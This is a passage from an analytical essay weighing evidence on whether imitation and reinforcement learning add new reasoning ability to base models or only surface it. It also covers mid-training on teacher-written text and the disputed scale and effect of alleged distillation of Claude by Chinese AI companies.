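By contrast, DeepSeek's 7B student, which was trained to imitate R1, solved clearly more problems than its base, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, no matter how many attempts each model had. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the student learned new reasoning patterns from R1.

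The difference makes sense given how the two methods learn. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each training problem perhaps eight times, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Meanwhile, training on easier problems can make its rare successes on the hard one even rarer. In imitation learning, the student can learn from every token of the teacher's solution, even if it has never solved the problem itself.

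### New knowledge or simply more data

Yue and colleagues' comparison doesn't show what the student learned from R1. Kim and colleagues tried to find out by separating a teacher's reasoning habits from its knowledge of mathematics.

They gave Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B 256 attempts at each of MATH's 7,500 training problems and threw out the problems it never solved. For each of the others, they collected up to four correct solutions from QwQ-32B and trained the model on them. They reasoned that the student would learn the teacher's way of working but no new knowledge, since it could already solve all of these problems at least occasionally. They compared this student with DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from the same base.

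Their own student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model shrank with more attempts, and the base eventually overtook it. The same thing happened with the models that Yue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Of 18 questions that the base answered correctly one to four times in 256 attempts, their student failed every time on seven, and DeepSeek's student on only two. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student scored 70.0% with 256 attempts, while the base scored 56.7% and did no better with 512.

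Kim and colleagues conclude that imitation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. Their experiment shows that imitation doesn't always extend what a model can solve, which is a useful correction to Yue and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that new knowledge makes the difference. DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples, while Kim and colleagues' student had at most 30,000, all on problems the base model could already solve. DeepSeek's student could have done better because it had more practice or harder problems. The gap on AIME is also only four questions out of 30.

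Another of their experiments gives some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only surfaces abilities the base model already has. When they trained the base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead trained it on correct answers from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%. The second set of answers must have had some quality that the first lacked, but the researchers couldn't identify it. The answers in the second set weren't longer, and they contained fewer words like "wait" and "alternatively". Yue and colleagues had found that a base model gives high probability to the answers of its trained version, but they tested this on only two AIME problems.

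### What a failure in 256 attempts means

A model that fails 256 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues calculate that such a run shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 1.2%. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model failed at four programming tasks in all of its 32 attempts, while a version with further training succeeded at every one. With 512 new attempts per task, the earlier model also solved all four, between 3 and 23 times each, so the further training had made the model much more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

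Mathematics has the opposite problem, because a model can get the right answer by luck. Someone guessing at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would solve about 23% of the questions in 256 attempts (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the model's reasoning. Among the hardest GSM8K questions the base model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but luck evidently doesn't explain most of the base model's successes.

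Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They argue that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning by this measure. Other replies accept the original pattern but interpret it differently. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes the losses at large $k$ as a tradeoff for gains on the first attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses mainly on problems that the base model solves unreliably, and treats these losses as preventable with better training.

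If reinforcement learning fails on hard problems because it has no successes to learn from, a few solutions from a teacher might get it started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, then ran reinforcement learning on a larger set. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. After training, the five models solved 226 of the 538 test problems they had failed on before.

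This would be strong evidence that a very small amount of imitation can extend what a model can do if some of the starting scores were not suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 9.2% on MATH-500, but about 43% in Guha and colleagues' figures. An 8B student model from DeepSeek, newer than the 7B one that scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, scores zero on that contest with one attempt. With 256 attempts it scores 16.7%, which is less than random guessing would give. The test probably cut long answers short or failed to read them. If so, the models may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems, but not to answer them in the required space or form.

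The trained models still failed on 350 problems in total, so they could no longer solve 38 that the starting models could. For Qwen3 8B, one of the five models, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did.

Base models can do a surprising amount of what their fine-tuned versions do, if someone samples enough answers and knows which one is right. They could already hold a conversation and do much of what reinforcement learning improved in these experiments. Training on a very large set of reasoning traces probably did add some ability to DeepSeek's student models.

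### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information it takes to make a base model good at a task. They measure this with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task at a given score is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score. The program may also have access to a model, in which case the model's own size doesn't count:

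$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use those parameters. Without a model, a program that solves grade-school word problems would presumably be enormous, because it would have to contain everything it needs to understand English and plan a calculation. A program that can use a model might need only a few lines. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model holds about the task.

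Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis means that for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model.

No procedure can find the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest for each score. To adapt the model, some programs put a few examples in the prompt, others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and the rest contain a small set of trained parameters to add to the model. A program's length includes these examples or parameters but not standard software libraries. The researchers compress the text using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up very little space.

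The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score against reference translations from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise instructions, such as to write without commas, took longer programs, and the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes. For comparison, the 7B model's pretraining text was about 24 terabytes.

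Most of the 4,358 bits probably encode program code rather than anything about mathematics. The shortest programs were mostly prompting programs, and the code alone for one of those takes 3,704 bits, which would leave around 650 bits for the compressed examples. So the headline result may just be the familiar finding that a base model does far better on word problems after seeing one or two worked solutions. It is good evidence that the model already had the ability and that little information was needed.

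Longer programs are harder to interpret, but even a short program can take a lot of work to find, and its length doesn't include that work. A program with trained parameters may be small even though the researchers trained those parameters on 395,000 maths examples. So a developer can't tell from the length of the final program how many teacher answers to collect.

A model could also learn something new from a small amount of information, such as the rule for leap years. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results show that pretrained models are very easy to adapt, but not that the adapted models have learned nothing.

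### The critics and the replies

Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the original hypothesis on the grounds that accuracy on reasoning tasks keeps rising as the number of examples grows. They argued that if pretraining had already supplied the capability, a handful of examples should have brought it all out. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert made the same criticism in 2025, and both concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

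The length of the program needed depends on the target score. Olmo3 32B needed half a kilobyte to reach 72.2% on GSM8K and up to 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4%. Much longer programs did not do substantially better. Scores can therefore keep rising with more data without contradicting the hypothesis, because the last few points may need far more information than the first fifty.

That answers the objection but makes the claim harder to disprove. The new definition refers to a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and the researchers deliberately don't say where either begins, so almost any curve that rises quickly at first would satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues' original version was also vague, but it at least made a testable prediction, that a small set of examples would be sufficient. That prediction failed for mathematics, if "sufficient" means enough to make the model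 as good as it can get.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that earlier studies show only that superficial methods can produce an assistant up to a point, and don't measure how much of the change is superficial. They retrained only the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, and counted whatever this could achieve as superficial. This wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning goes deeper.

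Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the test on Olmo3 7B and found that retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason to count an ability as already present only if retraining that layer can bring it out. They seem to be right, because a worked example in the prompt changes no parameters but can bring out arithmetic that retraining the output layer can't.

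Some evidence suggests that the layers fine-tuning changes most, those near the output, are not the ones where a change helps most with mathematics. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found the largest changes in roughly the last fifth of the layers. But OLMo2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K when only its middle layers were trained, against 28% with standard LoRA. Training only the top or bottom layers made results worse.

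### Whether pretraining sets a ceiling

Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a base model new facts, so the claim that fine-tuning can't add anything to what a model learned in pretraining is false if taken literally. An interesting version of the claim has to be limited to skills and to a stated amount of fine-tuning.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues took SmolLM3, a 3B model, after the first stage of pretraining and adapted it to GSM8K in every way they could think of. Their best result was 58.4%, while the finished version, after its developers' own post-training, scored 82.8%. On instruction-following, the corresponding scores were 49.6% and 70.5%.

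The developers' further training took the model 24 points past the best result the researchers got from the pretrained version, but that gap may overstate how much ability the training added. The developers' post-training data included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set and exercises modelled on the instruction-following test, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the effect. The 58.4% is also only the best result they found. Other data or longer training might have done better, and Qin and colleagues have shown how far millions of worked solutions can take a 3B model.

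The comparison also covers much more than fine-tuning. After the first stage, which used 8 trillion tokens, SmolLM3's developers trained it on another 3.2 trillion in later stages, then on 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data. The finished model was therefore trained on 40% more pretraining-style text than the early version, whose best score was 58.4%. An unknown part of the 24-point difference must come from that text. The figures show that SmolLM3 could exceed the early version's best score with further training, but not that fine-tuning alone would have been enough.

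One result from the same experiments favours surfacing. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. The researchers interpreted this as post-training surfacing what the model had learned in pretraining. When they started from random parameters, without pretraining, the best GSM8K score they could get was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained model.

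Program length overstates the difficulty in at least one case. SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6 gigabytes. Its three billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up nearly the same space, so the program presumably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers measured the GSM8K training data at only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter.

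The better evidence against a ceiling on skills comes from DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which solved more AIME 2025 problems with 256 attempts than its base did with 512. This is only one model, the difference is a few questions, and the base might have caught up after 10,000 attempts. But a skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answer, so whether fine-tuning added that skill or surfaced it would be mostly a question of wording.

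It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that the base model limits the student's performance when the fine-tuning data are fixed. Ye and colleagues showed this by training two generations of Qwen on the same 817 problems. The limit changes with the data, so it gives a developer good reason to choose a strong base but no reason to think that more or better data would be wasted.

### Why the Berkeley result can't decide

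All three claims predict the flat curves that Gudibande and colleagues put down to surfacing.

Three things could explain why more imitation data did not raise the scores. The base model may already have had the ability the tests measure, in which case the sample questions in the MMLU and GSM8K prompts had already brought out much of what LLaMA 13B could do, leaving little for training on the conversations to bring out. Adaptation may take so little information that the smallest dataset, at 0.3 million tokens, supplied all of it. Or pretraining may set a ceiling that the students had already reached before fine-tuning. In each case a better base model would raise the scores, as it did.

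The curves would look the same if all three claims were false and the conversations didn't cover what the tests measure. The later gains from reasoning traces support that explanation, but those students started from much better base models, so their gains don't prove that LLaMA 13B could have done the same.

Determining whether fine-tuning adds ability or surfaces it would require further tests on the original models. Sampling hundreds of answers per question would show whether the LLaMA models could already solve what ChatGPT solved, and training them on a large set of relevant traces would show whether they had reached a ceiling. The closest existing evidence for the first test is Touvron and colleagues' result on Natural Questions, where a few examples in the prompt helped about as much as targeted imitation. This suggests that fine-tuning surfaces ability, at least on a test of stored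 facts.

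## When imitation data approach the scale of pretraining

Gudibande and colleagues left open the possibility that a model could match its teacher without a better base model, given an "unwieldy" amount of imitation data. Some datasets are now more than a thousand times the size of theirs. Developers have also begun to use teacher-written text before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to distinguish training a base model from imitation.

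### How large the collections have become

Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that this amounts to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He also mentions that Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, had 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for DeepSeek-R1.

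| Text | Tokens | Multiple of the largest Berkeley dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Berkeley dataset | 150 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data | 6.4 billion | 43 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning data | 20 billion | 133 |
| Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | 150–400 billion | 1,000–2,700 |
| LLaMA's pretraining text | 1 trillion | 6,700 |

Anthropic's later allegations are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes these amounts to five companies:

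| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Anthropic counted them itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. China's commerce ministry says American officials' allegations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

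Lambert's conversion would turn 190 million exchanges into 2 to 5 trillion tokens, as much text as some models are trained on in all of pretraining. That probably far overestimates the amount of imitation data. An agent working through a long task often resends the earlier text at every step, so the same tokens may be counted many times. Many exchanges also produced no text for a student model to copy. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected, and that several companies had Claude grade other models' answers. But even at only 1,000 usable tokens per exchange, the total would be 190 billion, still over 1,000 times the Berkeley maximum.

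The companies also collected very different amounts of data, which the totals don't show. CNAS writes that the February tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's data. But MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert judged that this amount would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek's alleged July total was 80 times larger, so that judgement may no longer hold.

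### Teacher text inside the base model

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe mid-training in unusual detail because they released all their data. They pretrained their 32B model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on a 100-billion-token mixture. Much of the mixture is ordinary web pages and scientific papers, but other models wrote a good part of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning traces, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5 32B wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers called the model Olmo 3 Base only after this stage and another on long documents.

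They tested an intermediate version of the mixture with and without its reasoning traces and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same:

| Mid-training mixture | Maths | Code | Science multiple choice | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traces and instruction data | 43.1 | 23.3 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| With them | 48.7 | 24.4 | 64.9 | 50.7 |

The gain is modest outside maths, but the comparison probably understates the contribution of teachers because the first mixture presumably still contained other model-written text, such as the Reddit questions. But some of the instruction data came from older collections that people had written or adapted, so the difference isn't entirely due to teachers. In a smaller trial with 5 billion tokens, adding two new sets of traces to web text raised GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8% and HumanEval from 7.9% to 19.5%, while MMLU fell by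 1.5 points.

Mid-training of this kind makes the usual measure of imitation unreliable. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model scores 20 after pretraining, 35 after mid-training on a teacher's text and 40 after fine-tuning on more of it, and that the teacher scores 60. Imitation has closed (40 − 35) / (60 − 35) = 20% of the gap if measured from the released base model, which includes the mid-training, but (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 50% if measured from the end of pretraining. The 20% figure is lower because it counts the 15 points gained in mid-training as base model quality, although they also came from imitation.

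Anyone comparing two released base models may therefore be comparing two amounts of imitation data without knowing it. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open-weight models are released without their pretraining or mid-training data. Outsiders can't tell how much of a model's advantage as a student came from text by other models that was already in its training data.

### The same text at different stages

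In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters when a model sees reasoning data. They pretrained four 8B models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, reasoning examples made up a fifth of the data, about 200 billion tokens, which falls within Lambert's estimate for the February collections. One of these three used the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples, one used a larger and more varied NVIDIA collection of uneven quality, and one used both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on long reasoning traces.

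| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | – | 34.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| NVIDIA collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Scores are lower in the second column because the tests after fine-tuning were harder. The paper also gives the baseline a score of 26.6 after fine-tuning, apparently an average over several fine-tuning datasets, but 29.9 is its score after fine-tuning on the same traces as the other models.

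Akter and colleagues' test is too weak to support their firm conclusion that a model can't catch up through fine-tuning if it had no reasoning data in pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million examples, or roughly 40 to 55 billion tokens at the usual length of OpenThoughts traces. Doubling this for the baseline, which had no reasoning data in pretraining, added only about a quarter as much reasoning text as the other models had seen in pretraining. The baseline gained 4 points and finished 3 behind the weakest of the other models, so four or five times the data might have been enough to pass that model, though probably not the strongest.

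Repetition may also have hurt the model pretrained on OpenThoughts, a possibility the researchers don't discuss. By Lambert's count that dataset has around 10 billion tokens, so filling a 200-billion-token share with it would mean repeating every trace about 20 times. Akter and colleagues attribute the larger collection's advantage to its scale and diversity, but less repetition could explain some of it.

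Their most useful result for the 2023 question comes from trying the NVIDIA collection at both stages. In pretraining, it raised the average maths score from 47 to 76. In fine-tuning, doubling the amount left the overall average unchanged and lowered maths from 28 to 23. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning result would have drawn a flat curve much like the Berkeley one and concluded that the data were worthless. A very large, varied collection of uneven quality seems most useful in pretraining or mid-training, while fine-tuning works better with a smaller set of long, careful traces.

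The early advantage also persisted after reinforcement learning, when the model with both collections averaged 56.7, against 37.9 for the baseline, and scored 45.2% on AIME 2024, against 12.3%. This is evidence against the idea that later training makes early imitation irrelevant, although the researchers ran only one pass of reinforcement learning, and large companies do far more. The experiment also varied the kind of text but not who wrote it, so the same quantity of worked solutions by people might have helped just as much.

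### The case for a large contribution

Developers of the leading American models say distillation matters a great deal to their Chinese competitors. Anthropic maintains that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models. In its September report, Anthropic adds that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had allegedly collected. The report gives no scores, so outsiders can't compare this uplift with the effect of a better base model.

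According to the Hindustan Times, researchers think Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would therefore shorten the lag by somewhat less than three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan reached his estimate, and it can't be checked against the current lag because estimates of that lag differ by about as much as the effect he describes. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag at seven months, with a range from four to 14, and CFR, a think tank, puts it at six to eight.

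America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed consistently a few months behind since early 2025, and that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. But a constant shortage of computing power would also produce a constant lag, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) interprets the lag this way. Copying published methods would produce a similar delay.

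CNAS makes a different argument, that these capable firms in a fierce market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" by putting so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is a good reason to believe the data are worth their cost, but it is weak evidence of how large their effect is. A company short of processors might buy a teacher's answers simply to save its own computing power, even if it could have produced equally useful data itself. Lambert describes distillation this way, as a shortcut to more compute.

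CNAS also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which suggests that Chinese AI companies get such data elsewhere. Some more direct evidence comes from ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. Companies rarely make such admissions against their own interest, but ByteDance published no comparison, and one company's progress depends on many other things.

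Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek's student models matched the GPQA scores of models with several times more pretraining compute, and on MATH the apparent saving was more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI distrusts these figures because they vary so much between the two benchmarks. For a broader comparison, it uses Olmo 3, which came close to Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. It treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, which was only part of the training recipe. It tentatively concludes that distillation saves several times the compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not the tenfold that smaller labs would need to compete with the largest.

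### The case for a useful start

Lambert agrees that teacher data help, and thought the February volumes could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but disputes how much of the finished model's ability comes from them. In Lambert's view, imitation during mid-training and fine-tuning gives the model initial reasoning behaviour, which is followed by a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as that stage grows, and thinks it is most useful when developers extend a model to a new field, such as the research physics problems in the CritPt benchmark.

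Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same case more strongly. He calls teacher data a "cold start" and says the major advances come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, which in Millidge's view is also distillation, but from people. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but they copy models because it is cheaper. A lab with no teacher could sample many answers from its own model and train on the correct ones. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces.

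R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can start without a teacher, but smaller models do much worse that way. Qwen2.5 32B trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 26 points lower than the same model trained on R1's traces. Training a model on its own correct answers can also be a poor substitute for a teacher, since it raised accuracy by less than one point in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Millidge's broader point still holds, because R1 was DeepSeek's own model. A company that has trained one strong reasoner can use it to teach its smaller models without relying on an American model.

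A subtler problem with the claim that reinforcement learning supplies most of the gain is that the gains from the two stages don't simply add up. If, to use made-up rates again, a student solves certain problems 0.1% of the time, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts on only 0.8% of them, which leaves reinforcement learning almost nothing to reward. If imitating a teacher's traces first raises the success rate to 5%, that share becomes 34%, and reinforcement learning might eventually bring the rate to 80%. Measured stage by stage, imitation contributed 5 points and reinforcement learning 75, but without imitation the later gain would have come far more slowly or not at all.

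So Lambert and Millidge could be right about the size of each stage while the companies are right about the effect of losing the teacher. That depends on how often students start near zero. Millidge says this is rarely the main obstacle, and that good practice problems and reliable checking programs are much harder to find. This is plausible for mathematics, where open models are already strong and worked solutions are plentiful, but less convincing for long agent tasks, which Anthropic says most of the companies were targeting.

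The growth of reinforcement learning is not clear evidence for either side. The Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Lambert would see that as a sign that imitation's share is shrinking. But the teacher's traces also contain more of what it learned from that training, which makes them more worth copying.

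Each side has an interest in its answer. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from copying its models, while Lambert and Millidge both build models using other models' text. Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions over distillation in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, but still describe the amount of capability transferred as "unclear and disputed".

### The missing comparison

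An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same, would settle most of this. Researchers would take one base model through mid-training, fine-tuning and full-scale reinforcement learning twice, once with teacher-written text and once without. CNAS describes such an experiment for a Chinese model and explains that no outsider can run it because the base model, the company's own data and the collected exchanges are all out of reach, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

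A smaller public version would be much cheaper. The two models could share their pretraining and diverge only at mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that mid-training, the long-document stage and later training of Olmo 3 32B took about 11 or 12 days on 1,024 processors. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, a second run through those stages would cost under $600,000. The Olmo 3 comparison stopped at the base model. Akter and colleagues continued through reinforcement learning but didn't separate teacher-written text from other reasoning data.

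The run without a teacher should also get other data in place of the teacher's, such as expert-written solutions or the model's own filtered answers, because a company that lost access to Claude would look for substitutes. The researchers would also have to remove reasoning traces from the pretraining text. Millidge doubts that Microsoft managed to remove all of them from the data for a recent model, since so many are now on the web.

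Anthropic may have started a rough natural experiment. On 12 October 2026 it said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens extracted from Claude by 90% to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). If Khan is right, Chinese models trained mainly on data collected after that date should fall further behind. The effect could be slow to appear, because the companies still have the data they collected earlier and can turn to other teachers. The data they can still extract may also be enough to be useful. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a 99% cut in the September total would leave 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six students.
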